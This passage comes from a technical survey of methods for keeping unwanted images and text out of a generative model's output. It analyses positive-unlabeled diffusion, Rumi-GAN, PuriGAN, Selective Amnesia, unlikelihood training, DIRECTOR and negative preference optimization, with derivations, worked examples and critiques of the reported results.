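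With the floor, when $L_U-\beta L_M$ falls below zero, the algorithm takes steps to raise it, which it can do by raising the loss on the unlabeled pictures. That loss has no upper limit, and on Stable Diffusion training diverged. Takahashi and colleagues replaced the floor with the absolute value $|L_U-\beta L_M|$, and training became stable. The absolute value also reverses direction below zero, and differs only in that the algorithm continues to apply the penalty during the reversed steps. It is not obvious why this difference should be enough. They also trained the PU model with a tenth of the learning rate that they used for the other two, which may have contributed to both the stability and the result.

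The experiment is a demonstration on 100 pictures, and it tests only requests for a middle-aged man. Requests for Brad Pitt by name are a different problem, because the original model learned his face from many other pictures.

### Why the penalty alone works in V-ABC but not in diffusion

V-ABC and the penalty-only diffusion model both wrongly treat all unlabeled data as wanted. Yet V-ABC reduced the unwanted rate from 8.31% to 0.14%, while the diffusion model barely improved on ordinary training, with its non-sensitive rate on MNIST rising from 0.904 to 0.908. Nobody has run the experiment that would explain this difference, but there are several plausible hypotheses.

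The most likely one is $\gamma$, which V-ABC has and the diffusion model lacks. Without the PU correction, unmarked 8s pull the loss down with strength $\beta$, and marked 8s push it up with strength $\gamma/(e^{\gamma\ell}-1)$. If the model can't tell marked 8s from unmarked ones, the forces balance at

$$\ell=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\Big)$$

With $\beta=0.08$, as in the V-ABC experiment on 8s, this is 2.6 for $\gamma=1$ and 9.7 for $\gamma=0.05$. In V-ABC's units, these correspond to squared pixel distances of 13 and 49 between an 8 and its reconstruction. The average squared distance between an MNIST digit and the average of all digits is about 53, so at $\gamma=0.05$ the model settles where it reconstructs an 8 hardly better than if it output that average image. At $\gamma=1$, the reconstruction could still be a recognizable 8.

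The four-picture example gives the same answer for whole distributions. Suppose that a generator can give the landscape A, the portrait B, the wound C and the torture scene D any probabilities $q$, and that its loss is exactly $-\log q(x)$. Minimizing each objective gives:

| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| Penalty only, $\gamma=1$ | 0.448 | 0.359 | 0.123 | 0.070 |
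| Penalty only, $\gamma=0.05$ | 0.527 | 0.421 | 0.043 | 0.009 |
| Penalty with PU correction, $\gamma=1$ | 0.506 | 0.405 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Subtraction target | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 |

The penalty alone leaves most of the torture scenes in place at $\gamma=1$ and removes nearly all of them at $\gamma=0.05$. A small $\gamma$ can make up for ignoring the contamination, but it also removes more than half of the wanted wound pictures. The PU correction eliminates D and comes close to the subtraction target. V-ABC avoids the near end of the lower moon, which looks like the same loss of doubtful items.

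The scale of the loss may make the problem worse for diffusion. Takahashi and colleagues write the loss as the sum of the squared errors of all the values in an image, and a 32-by-32 color image has 3,072 values. If each squared error is only 0.01, the loss is about 31 and the penalty's push is less than $10^{-13}$. The pull from unmarked examples is about 0.09, so the penalty has almost no effect. But diffusion programs often average the errors instead. The loss would then usually be below 1 and the push would be strong, so the failure would need another explanation.

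Results from anomaly detection support the idea that the penalty had faded, and they show that the failure isn't limited to diffusion models. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues trained Yamanaka and colleagues' autoencoder, which has no $\gamma$, on contaminated data. On MNIST its average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.912 for an ordinary autoencoder that ignored the marked anomalies. On pictures of clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects, the two scores were identical to three decimal places, as one would expect from a penalty that did almost nothing. With the PU correction, Takahashi and colleagues' autoencoder reached 0.983 on MNIST and also scored higher on the other three datasets.

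Model size may also matter. V-ABC's encoder and decoder each had two hidden layers, with 300 and 100 units. A network this small can memorize few individual images, so it probably treats marked and unmarked 8s alike. A large diffusion network could learn to model the 2,500 marked images badly and the unmarked ones well, much as a flexible PU classifier memorizes its labels.

Another difference is that V-ABC can discard an 8 at the encoder by giving it a nearly random code. A diffusion model has no such bottleneck and always receives the noisy image. At the noisiest steps, an even digit looks just like an odd one, so the network can't raise its loss on one without raising it on the other. Adding $\gamma$ to the penalty-only diffusion model and running V-ABC with $\gamma=1$ would be a simple way to distinguish between these hypotheses. Bergamin and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ increased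 V-ABC's unwanted rate, which fits the first hypothesis.

### Selective Amnesia: replacing a labeled concept

Another way to avoid the divergence is to never raise a loss. In *Selective Amnesia*, Heng and Soh (2023) start with a trained conditional generator and train it to produce something else when given a label it should forget, such as the digit 0.

Heng and Soh first tried to push down the evidence lower bound for 0s in a variational autoencoder. The model kept producing 0s, and its other digits deteriorated even though training continued on them. Heng and Soh point out a problem separate from divergence, which is that autoencoders and diffusion models supply only a lower bound on an image's log-probability, and lowering that bound does not necessarily lower the log-probability itself. V-ABC and PU diffusion have the same problem. A high loss on 8s does not prove that 8s are improbable,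 so evidence that these methods work has to come from the images they generate.

Heng and Soh's final objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(x|c_f)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|c_f)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p(x|c_r)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|c_r)\big]-\eta\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The first term trains the model to generate images from a substitute distribution $q$, for example random pixels, when given the forgotten label $c_f$. The second preserves the model's output for the remaining labels $c_r$, using images that the original model generated, so the method doesn't need the original training data. The last term penalizes changes to the original weights $\theta_i^*$, especially to weights with a large $F_i$, which measures how strongly the model's output depends on a weight. Because training now raises both probabilities, it can safely use the lower bound for each. If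 the model fits the substitute perfectly, the average log-probability of the forgotten images under that label falls by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so a substitute very different from the original images removes them more thoroughly.

After this training on MNIST, a classifier gave images generated for the label 0 an average 5.8% probability of being a 0, down from 96.7%. On STL10, the probability for airplanes fell from 98.7% to 1.9%, while the FID of the other classes worsened from 14.5 to 18.0. Without the generated examples of remembered classes, FID on CIFAR-10 worsened from about 9 to 126.

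The method assumes that the labels to forget and the labels to remember don't overlap, and that every unwanted image has a label to forget. In a contaminated collection, some unwanted images have a label to remember. If a model has the labels "unlabeled" and "unwanted", replacing everything under "unwanted" with random pixels leaves the torture scenes under "unlabeled" in place. The second term reinforces them, because one in ten of the images it preserves is a torture scene.

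*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* notes that methods for erasing a concept need a prompt, class or distribution to replace it, and a request to remove particular training images doesn't include one. General-purpose unlearning methods don't need a replacement, but they either were unstable or failed to remove the images.

Takahashi and colleagues adapted their Stable Diffusion test from one of Heng and Soh's experiments, and their change shows how the two problems differ. Heng and Soh trained the model to answer the prompt "Brad Pitt" with pictures of ordinary middle-aged men. A face detector's average probability of recognizing him fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Takahashi and colleagues mixed pictures of Pitt into the training pictures of middle-aged men, so changing the model's response to his name would not remove him.

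## Discriminators that reject unwanted examples: adversarial training

An adversarial network avoids the divergence caused by raising a loss on unwanted images. Its discriminator can learn to label marked 8s as fake, as in D-GAN. The discriminator's loss on a marked 8 then approaches zero as its score for that image approaches 0, and the loss cannot go below zero. Several other methods use nearly the same loss as D-GAN but make different assumptions about the training data.

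### Rumi-GAN

Asokan and Seelamantula (2020), in *Teaching a GAN What Not to Learn*, assumed that the trainer has clean examples of both classes. They named their method Rumi-GAN after the Persian poet, whom they quote as saying, "The art of knowing is knowing what to ignore." The discriminator maximizes

$$a\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wanted}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

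where $a$ and $w$ are the weights on wanted and unwanted data. Setting $a=1$ and $w=0$ gives an ordinary adversarial network. If $q$ is the generator's distribution, the best discriminator and the resulting best generator are

$$D(x)=\frac{a\,p_{\text{wanted}}(x)}{a\,p_{\text{wanted}}(x)+q(x)+w\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)},\qquad q(x)=(1+w)\,p_{\text{wanted}}(x)-w\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)$$

The formula for $q$ gives the torture scene D a negative probability for any positive $w$, so it needs a correction. The true optimum sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest, giving $q(x)=\max\{0,\;t\,p_{\text{wanted}}(x)-w\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)\}$, where $t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is exactly $p_{\text{wanted}}$ when the classes do not overlap, but any overlap makes the generator produce some wanted examples too rarely. In the four-picture example with $w=0.1$, it produces the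 wound picture C 5.5% of the time, although C makes up 10% of the clean data.

Asokan and Seelamantula write that this version always learns a mixture of the two classes. That is true only if $w$ is negative, which their formula allows. In one test with even digits as the wanted class, they set $a=0.8$ and $w=-0.2$. The optimum is then 80% even digits and 20% odd ones, because a negative weight rewards the discriminator for accepting unwanted images. The generator produced some odd digits, which they took as confirmation of their analysis. A positive weight would have been the natural choice for avoiding odd digits.

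They preferred a least-squares version, in which the discriminator learns to output a different target number for wanted, unwanted and generated images. With suitable targets and weights, this version's optimum is $p_{\text{wanted}}$ even when the classes overlap. This requires a higher target for unwanted images than for generated ones, but their main experiments used the opposite order, with −1 for unwanted images and 0 for generated ones.

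Some experiments used very little wanted data. In one set, the wanted class was 200 images of a single digit, such as 5, and all the other digits were unwanted. Averaged over the choice of digit, Rumi-GAN's FID was 118.9, better than the 128.6 of an ordinary network trained on the 200 images alone. On celebrity faces the scores were 169.3 and 226.3, and on CIFAR-10 they were 217.2 and 231.0. All of these scores are poor, but the improvements suggest that unwanted images can help a network learn about images in general. Conditional generators trained on the same data tended to drift towards the larger, unwanted class, and one of them had an FID of 355 on CIFAR-10.

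If the "wanted" set is a contaminated collection, $p_U$ replaces $p_{\text{wanted}}$ in the formula, which gives $q=(1+w)\,p_U-w\,p_{\text{unwanted}}$. This equals $p_{\text{wanted}}$ when $w=\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 0.25 in the example. So Rumi-GAN can solve the negative-unlabeled problem without any change to its loss, as long as the trainer knows the contamination rate $\beta$ and sets $w$ accordingly.

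### Making unwanted examples by distortion

*Negative Data Augmentation* also assumes clean training data, but its unwanted examples are distorted copies of good images. The discriminator learns to tell real images from a mix of generated and distorted ones. The most successful distortion, called jigsaw, cuts an image into quarters and shuffles them. This preserves the textures but disrupts the overall arrangement, so the discriminator has to learn what a properly arranged image looks like.

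The paper proves that the generator's optimum is still the distribution of the real data, provided that no distorted image could also be a real one. The distorted images are meant to help a network with limited data get closer to that optimum.

On CIFAR-10, jigsaw images reduced the FID of BigGAN, a large adversarial network, from 18.6 to 12.6. Images with added Gaussian noise made no difference (18.7), presumably because the discriminator already rejected noisy images. Mirror images raised the FID to 124.3. A mirrored photograph of a horse is still a realistic photograph of a horse, so the theorem's condition fails and the discriminator learns to reject wanted data. Using the same mirror images as additional real examples lowered the FID to 16.7.

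Another experiment shows that unwanted examples can suppress outputs absent from the wanted training data. A network trained only on pictures of six dots generated pictures with two to eight dots. When the discriminator was also trained to classify pictures of four, five and seven dots as fake, the generator generated only pictures of six.

### PuriGAN: contaminated training data

Tian and colleagues designed their method, PuriGAN (for "purified" GAN), for a contaminated collection plus a set of marked examples. It uses squared errors, with a target of 1 for unlabeled images and 0 for generated ones. In the simpler, two-level version, marked images also have a target of 0, and the discriminator minimizes

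$$\mathbb{E}_U\big[(D(x)-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[D(G(z))^2\big]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}\big[D(x)^2\big]$$

The best discriminator is $D(x)=p_U(x)/(p_U(x)+q(x)+w\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x))$. The generator is then trained to bring the discriminator's scores close to a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. According to Tian and colleagues' first theorem, the generator's optimum is $p_{\text{wanted}}$ if wanted and unwanted data do not overlap and $w$ goes to infinity.

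The infinite weight is often unnecessary. At $w=1$, the value used in all the main experiments, the same objective is minimized at $q(x)=\max\{0,\;t\,p_U(x)-p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)\}$, which is also D-GAN's solution. This equals $p_{\text{wanted}}$ if the classes do not overlap and less than half of the collection is unwanted. The overlap condition matters more than the limit on the unwanted share. In the four-picture example, the two-level version deletes the wound picture, as D-GAN does.

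The three-level version handles overlap by giving marked images their own target, $d$. With $w=1$, the best discriminator becomes

$$D(x)=\frac{p_U(x)+d\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}{p_U(x)+q(x)+p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}$$

The second theorem states that the generator's optimum is $p_{\text{wanted}}$, with or without overlap, if

$$d=\frac{2\pi-1}{\pi+1},\qquad \pi=1-\beta$$

To check this, set $q=p_{\text{wanted}}$ and write $p_U$ as $\pi\,p_{\text{wanted}}+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{unwanted}}$. The discriminator becomes

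$$D(x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{wanted}}(x)+(1-\pi+d)\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}{(1+\pi)\,p_{\text{wanted}}(x)+(2-\pi)\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}$$

With the prescribed $d$, the coefficient $1-\pi+d$ equals $\pi(2-\pi)/(1+\pi)$. The numerator is therefore exactly $\pi/(1+\pi)$ times the denominator, and every image gets the score $\pi/(1+\pi)$. In the example, $\beta=0.2$, so $d=1/3$ and the score should be $0.8/1.8\approx0.444$:

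| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_U+d\,p_{\text{unwanted}}$ | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.347 | 0.267 |
| $p_U+p_{\text{wanted}}+p_{\text{unwanted}}$ | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.600 |
| Discriminator's score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

The generator minimizes the average squared distance between the score and $c$, taken over unlabeled, marked and generated images. The average score is $(1+d)/3$ whatever the generator does, so the generator can reduce this distance only by reducing the spread of the scores. A constant score is therefore optimal because it has no spread.

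The three-level loss is the least-squares Rumi-GAN loss with targets of 1, $d$ and 0, so the theorem also follows from Asokan and Seelamantula's general formula. Tian and colleagues' contribution was to apply such a loss to contaminated data and work out the right target. That target depends on $\beta$, which the trainer has to estimate.

### What the theorems leave open

Tian and colleagues prove only where the objective has its minimum, although they write that the generator "will converge" to the wanted distribution. The proofs assume unlimited data, a generator that can produce any distribution, and a discriminator that is always optimal for the current generator. Real training alternates small updates to two finite networks. It may circle the optimum without reaching it, or the generator may collapse to producing a few kinds of image.

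The theorem holds for any $c$ between 0 and 1, because $c$ does not affect where the minimum lies. But $c$ does matter in training, where the generator takes a step with the discriminator held fixed. Near the optimum in the example, images that the generator produces too often score slightly below 0.444, and images that it produces too rarely score slightly above. A step with $c=0.6$ raises the scores of the generated images and so moves the generator towards the images it produces too rarely, whereas $c=0.2$ would move it towards those it already produces too often. Tian and colleagues tried only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. All three are safe because they exceed $\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is below 0.5 for any contaminated collection, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer them.

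### PuriGAN's results

For most datasets, Tian and colleagues chose one category at random as wanted and five others as unwanted. CelebA has no such categories, so they separated bald from non-bald celebrities. In the main comparison, 40% of the training images were unwanted, and the marked set was a fifth the size of the training set. They repeated each experiment ten times and computed FID against test images of the wanted class.

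One of the baselines filters the data before training the generator. A classifier trained with Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative risk removes images that look unwanted, and an adversarial network then trains on the rest. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the FID. "NDA" is the network from *Negative Data Augmentation*, Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures, and SVHN is a collection of house-number pictures.

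| | Plain | Rumi-GAN | Filter, then plain | Filter, then NDA | PuriGAN, two-level | PuriGAN, three-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26.9 ± 5.7 | 13.3 ± 2.4 | 15.2 ± 3.2 | 10.4 ± 3.1 | 9.7 ± 1.9 | 9.5 ± 1.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.4 ± 6.8 | 37.2 ± 4.4 | 46.9 ± 5.1 | 44.4 ± 5.4 | 37.6 ± 4.6 | 34.9 ± 3.2 |
| SVHN | 28.5 ± 4.9 | 21.1 ± 2.5 | 26.4 ± 3.9 | 23.2 ± 3.5 | 20.3 ± 2.4 | 19.6 ± 3.6 |
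| CelebA | 49.3 ± 1.9 | 42.4 ± 1.9 | 44.8 ± 2.3 | 46.3 ± 2.8 | 36.4 ± 1.5 | 35.7 ± 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.1 ± 9.9 | 56.3 ± 10.7 | 59.3 ± 10.7 | 70.1 ± 11.8 | 54.7 ± 10.4 | 52.7 ± 10.6 |

The three-level version of PuriGAN has the best mean on every dataset, but some of its leads are within the noise. With ten runs per method, the standard error of each mean is about a third of the standard deviation across runs. The lead over the plain network is clear on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where the gap is 8.4 with a standard error of about 4.6. The lead over Rumi-GAN is clear on MNIST and CelebA but not on the other three datasets. On MNIST, filtering followed by NDA did about as well as PuriGAN. The two versions of PuriGAN are too close to tell apart on any dataset, so the experiments don't show that the extra target helps. This is expected when the classes are separate categories, because both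 versions then have the same optimum.

The large deviations on CIFAR-10 probably have little to do with contamination. Each repeat also drew new categories, and some categories are harder to generate than others. The plain network's deviation was 9.5 even with no unwanted images in the training set. On CelebA, where there is only one way to divide the images, the deviations are much smaller. If every method received the same ten CIFAR-10 draws, comparing them draw by draw might reveal differences that the table does not show.

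PuriGAN also outperformed the plain network on uncontaminated MNIST data, with an FID of 7.8 compared with 14.0. The marked examples evidently help even when there are no unwanted images to remove, much as distorted images do. The effect of contamination is clearer from how much each FID worsened as the unwanted share rose from 0 to 40%, which was 13 points for the plain network and less than 2 for PuriGAN.

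Rumi-GAN produced good results even though its loss assumes clean data and 40% of its "wanted" images were unwanted. This is possible because, when the categories do not overlap, any sufficiently large weight on the examples marked as unwanted cancels the contamination, regardless of what the trainer assumes about the collection.

Tian and colleagues did not report what share of the generated images were unwanted, and FID is an imperfect substitute. For example, Gligić and Farahi trained a generator adversarially on a collection that was 60% contamination, without any correction. When the contamination was handwritten Japanese characters, this generator's FID was competitive with that of their corrected method, although its output was further from clean digits by a kernel-based distance.

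In the main experiments, the wanted data is a single category and the unwanted data is more varied, which is the reverse of the usual problem. PuriGAN still had the best FID of the methods compared in a further test with several wanted categories and 50% contamination.

### Invalid engineering designs

In engineering, unwanted examples are often easy to get because software can check whether a design breaks a rule. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, trained generators on valid designs and used invalid ones as unwanted examples. Their experiments test whether unwanted examples help a generator stay within a boundary that lies close to good designs, though this is not quite negative-unlabeled learning because the wanted data is clean.

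On a two-dimensional test problem, a network trained on 1,000 valid points produced invalid ones 10.7% of the time. Training on 16,000 valid points did not lower this rate (11.9%), but adding 1,000 invalid points to the original 1,000 valid ones reduced it to 2.0%.

They then compared three adversarial networks on twelve design tasks, such as gearboxes, bicycle frames and ship hulls. The first was an ordinary network, and the second treated invalid designs as fakes, as Rumi-GAN does. The third was their own. Its discriminator has separate outputs for valid, invalid and generated designs, and its generator receives a bonus for variety.

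Treating invalid designs as fakes significantly lowered the share of invalid output on eight of the twelve tasks. For car bodies that had to pass an impact test, it fell from 4.8% to 1.9%. But the car bodies became less varied, and on four tasks the designs matched the distribution of valid designs significantly less well. Regenwetter and colleagues' own network reduced the invalid share for car bodies only to 3.8%, but its designs were more varied than the ordinary network's. All three networks did poorly on ship hulls, with more than 90% of the generated hulls invalid.

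Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the generator avoiding the boundary, which makes it miss the valid designs nearby. In their most serious case, a network that treated invalid designs as fakes produced a batch of 32 structures that were variations on a handful of designs.

The choice of unwanted examples mattered as much as the choice of network. The task that produced those 32 structures was to generate load-bearing shapes without disconnected pieces, and an ordinary network failed at it 32.8% of the time. The Rumi-style network failed 28.2% of the time when the invalid examples were made by adding loose pieces to good shapes, and the rate varied greatly between runs. It failed only 15.5% of the time when the invalid examples were generated by an ordinary network, which shows the discriminator mistakes that a generator really makes.

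Regenwetter and colleagues also tried rejection, using a classifier trained on valid and invalid designs to discard bad output. This gave higher validity than even their best generator but required more computation. For ship hulls, they estimated that an ordinary generator with rejection would take 33 times as long per hull as a generator trained on invalid designs.

### Game levels

Bazzaz and Cooper (2024), in *Controllable Game Level Generation*, tested Rumi-GAN on pieces of Super Mario Bros. levels and on a simple cave game. A level counts as playable if a path leads from its start to its end. For each game, they had 9,000 playable levels and 9,000 unplayable ones with similar local patterns. They generated 500 levels from each trained model.

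| Playable levels | Ordinary network | Rumi-GAN | Conditional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 67.8% | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Cave | 87.0% | 89.6% | 66.6% |

Bazzaz and Cooper conclude that unplayable examples can help, but the evidence for Rumi-GAN is weak. With 500 levels per model, its gains of 4.2 and 2.6 points are each less than 1.5 standard errors, and those errors don't include variation between training runs. The conditional network's gain on Mario and its loss on Cave are both too large to be sampling noise.

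In a harder test, the generators had to produce playable levels with a specified number of pipes or treasures. The unwanted examples included both unplayable levels and levels with the wrong number. Rumi-GAN met both requirements in 18.8% of its Mario levels, compared with 24.0% for an ordinary network trained only on levels that met them. When the target was three pipes, none of Rumi-GAN's 500 levels met both requirements. On Cave, all the methods scored about 13%. Bazzaz and Cooper suggest that a model has to distinguish between the reasons an example is unwanted, which a single "fake" label does not allow. A playable level with two pipes is only one pipe short of the three-pipe target, so rejecting it may also teach the discriminator to reject much of what makes a level playable.

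### Adversarial methods since 2023

Adversarial methods are now mainly of historical interest or used as baselines. PuriGAN dates from 2023, and the more recent methods of Takahashi and colleagues, Takagi and Sugiyama, and Gligić and Farahi do not rely on adversarial training.

*Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) describes a way to remove bad training data without examples marked as unwanted. The method estimates how each training image affects a quality score such as FID, removes the images that make the score worse, and retrains the network. The removed images may not be the ones a user would call unwanted.

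## Unwanted text: penalties, classifiers and tags in language models

The bounded penalty takes its simplest form in language models, because they compute the exact probability of each next token. If the loss on a token with probability $p$ is $\ell=-\log p$, then $e^{-\ell}=p$, and the penalty $-\log(1-e^{-\ell})$ becomes $-\log(1-p)$.

### Unlikelihood training

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced this penalty for text, the same year that Yamanaka and colleagues introduced theirs for anomaly detection. They treated repetition as the unwanted text. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

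At each position $t$, they collect a set $C_t$ of tokens that should not come next and minimize

$$-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the true next token $x_t$, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty. The penalty now pushes up the loss of an unwanted token with strength $p/(1-p)$, which shrinks as the token becomes less probable, as it does for images.

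The set $C_t$ contains every earlier token of the passage except the one that comes next. A word like "river" is therefore unwanted at one position and correct at another, depending only on what precedes it. Whether text is offensive or dangerous also depends on context. "Shoot" is harmless in "shoot the film", and a penalty on $p(c\mid x_{<t})$ can lower the word's probability after some words without lowering it after others.

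This penalty is deliberately crude. Suppose a word from earlier in the passage comes next half the time. The other half of the time it is penalized, so with $\alpha=1$ and no other penalized words, the loss is lowest when the model gives the word a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Welleck and colleagues had reason to accept some bias against repetition, because 62% of their ordinary model's predicted tokens had already appeared in the preceding 128 words, compared with 49% of the true next tokens. In a second version, which took fewer than 1,500 updates, they let the model write its own continuations and penalized the repeated sequences in them.

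Repetition is an easy case because a program can find every instance. With toxic text, the trainer depends on marks, and unmarked examples pull the other way. Suppose that in some context an unwanted token follows in a share $b$ of the ordinary corpus, and that marked examples add the penalty with weight $w$. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$-b\log p-(1-b)\log(1-p)-w\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=b/(1+w)$. With $w=1$, training halves the probability of the unwanted token and then stops. The positive-unlabeled correction that Takahashi and colleagues use for images would add $b\log p$, estimated from the marked examples. This cancels the first term and lowers the optimum to zero. Unlikelihood training has no such correction.

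Penalizing a whole toxic sentence also penalizes the harmless words in it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compared this penalty with leaving the toxic tokens in the text but training the model to predict only the other tokens. They continued training a billion-parameter language model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents, and used a classifier to find the toxic sentences. Compared with ordinary training on the same documents, both methods made the model better at recognizing toxicity and made its output less toxic. But the penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 17.9, compared with 17.1 when the toxic tokens had no loss.

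Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors, with the authors' names as the unwanted tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning, 34.3% of the answers contained such a name. This fell to 4.1% when the names were excluded from the loss and to 1.5% when they were penalized. The share of fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8% with exclusion and 22.3% with the penalty. Excluding the names was almost as effective as penalizing them, at least when the trainer knew where every name was.

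The labels in the toxicity experiment were less certain. A classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into 97 million tokens of harmless text, 81 million of possibly toxic text and 34 million of definitely toxic text. Penalizing the possibly toxic text slightly degraded the model, so the version with the penalty trained on that group as ordinary text and learned to generate any toxic text in it.

### DIRECTOR: a classifier inside the language model

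Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, kept ordinary training and gave the network a second output layer, or head. The first head predicts the next token as usual. The second gives, for every possible next token, the probability that the text is safe if that token comes next. The heads share the rest of the network and train on alternate batches, the first on ordinary text and the second on comments labeled safe or unsafe. During generation, the model combines them:

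$$P(x_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(\text{safe})^{\gamma}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\gamma=0$ gives the ordinary model. This is the tilted target applied one token at a time, with $\gamma$ as the avoidance strength $\lambda$. At $\gamma=1$, whole passages follow the tilted target exactly if the classifier head correctly predicts whether the finished passage will be safe. Each step then multiplies the new token's ordinary probability by the chance of a safe ending after that token, divided by the chance before it. Over the whole passage these ratios cancel, leaving the passage's ordinary probability times the probability that it is safe, rescaled. This is the subtraction target. Above $\gamma=1$ the ratios no longer cancel, so whole passages only roughly follow the tilted target. Arora and colleagues' best model for safety used $\gamma=5$.

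Researchers tested DIRECTOR on a chatbot with 400 million parameters that had learned from Reddit conversations and tended to reply abusively to abusive messages. The prompts were toxic comments from Wikipedia. A separate classifier rated just over 60% of the original chatbot's replies as safe, and up to 90% of DIRECTOR's. Generating several replies and choosing the safest reached 75%. DIRECTOR did about as well as the original chatbot in ordinary conversation and was nearly as fast. Two methods that run a second network at every token were roughly 9 and 16 times slower than the original.

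Human judges found 107 of 150 DIRECTOR replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of 150 (36%) for the original chatbot. Both rates are far below the classifier's figures, so the classifier was evidently too lenient, but the gap between the two models was similar by either measure. The judges preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times and the original's 17 times, with 66 ties. Some of DIRECTOR's safe replies were rather generic apologies.

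DIRECTOR can also learn to avoid repetition if a program labels the repeated tokens. It did better than token-by-token unlikelihood training and slightly worse than the version that penalizes the model's own continuations.

DIRECTOR can still work when the ordinary text contains unmarked abuse, because the first head can learn the abuse and the second can suppress it during generation. In this respect it resembles rejection. But its classifier needs labeled safe text, which negative-unlabeled learning lacks, and the method does not adjust for how common unsafe text is. Suppose that half of the labeled comments are unsafe but only 5% of the corpus is. A reply that the classifier scores as 50% likely to be safe is then 95% likely to be safe, and the method suppresses it far too strongly. Arora and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by trying several values, which may partly compensate for such errors.

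### Negative preference optimization

When the unwanted item is a whole passage, $-\log(1-p)$ gives almost no training signal because $p$ is so small. A passage of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.3, has a probability of about $10^{-52}$. The gradient with respect to $\log p$, which is $p/(1-p)$, is then practically zero before training begins, even if the model is quite likely to write something similar.

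Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, avoid this by comparing the passage's probability with its probability under the original model. Let $r=p_\theta(y|x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be this ratio for an unwanted answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Their loss is

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}\big[\log(1+r^{\tau})\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature parameter (strictly an inverse temperature, which they write as $\beta$). They obtained it from direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, by dropping the better answers.

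For small $\tau$, $r^\tau\approx1+\tau\log r$, so $\log(1+r^\tau)\approx\log 2+\tfrac{\tau}{2}\log r$. The loss becomes

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\log 2+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\log r]$$

The first term is constant. Minimizing the second is plain gradient ascent on the ordinary loss of the unwanted answers, and it lowers their log-probability without limit.

With a larger $\tau$, the push is $2r^\tau/(1+r^\tau)$. It starts at 1 however long the answer is, and fades as the answer becomes less probable than it was originally. Once the probability has fallen a hundredfold, the push is 0.77 with $\tau=0.1$ and 0.02 with $\tau=1$. Suppose a push of 1 raises the loss on an answer by 1 per step. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has raised it by 1,000, while negative preference optimization with $\tau=1$ has raised it by about 7.6. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier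 with few, nearly unrelated examples to forget. The distance the classifier's weights move from their starting point is proportional to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization. Training with negative preference optimization still diverges, but slowly enough to leave plenty of time to stop.

Negative preference optimization was tested on a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and had to forget some of them. It succeeded if a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one trained without those authors, with a p-value above 0.05. This criterion is fairly weak, because the test can miss a real difference. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only negative preference optimization combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed while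 keeping the model useful. Gradient ascent never passed at that level. When the model had to forget only 1%, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then collapsed.

The criterion also shows why the method does not correct for contamination. The target is a model trained on everything except the marked text. If 20% of a corpus is unwanted and somebody marks a tenth of that, 18.4% of the remaining text is still unwanted. A model that met the criterion perfectly would reproduce this share, and the ordinary training that protects the rest of the model's knowledge reinforces it.

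### Keeping unwanted text but marking it

According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognizing toxic text. This is a disadvantage for moderation tools and for chatbots facing abusive users, which need to recognize such text.

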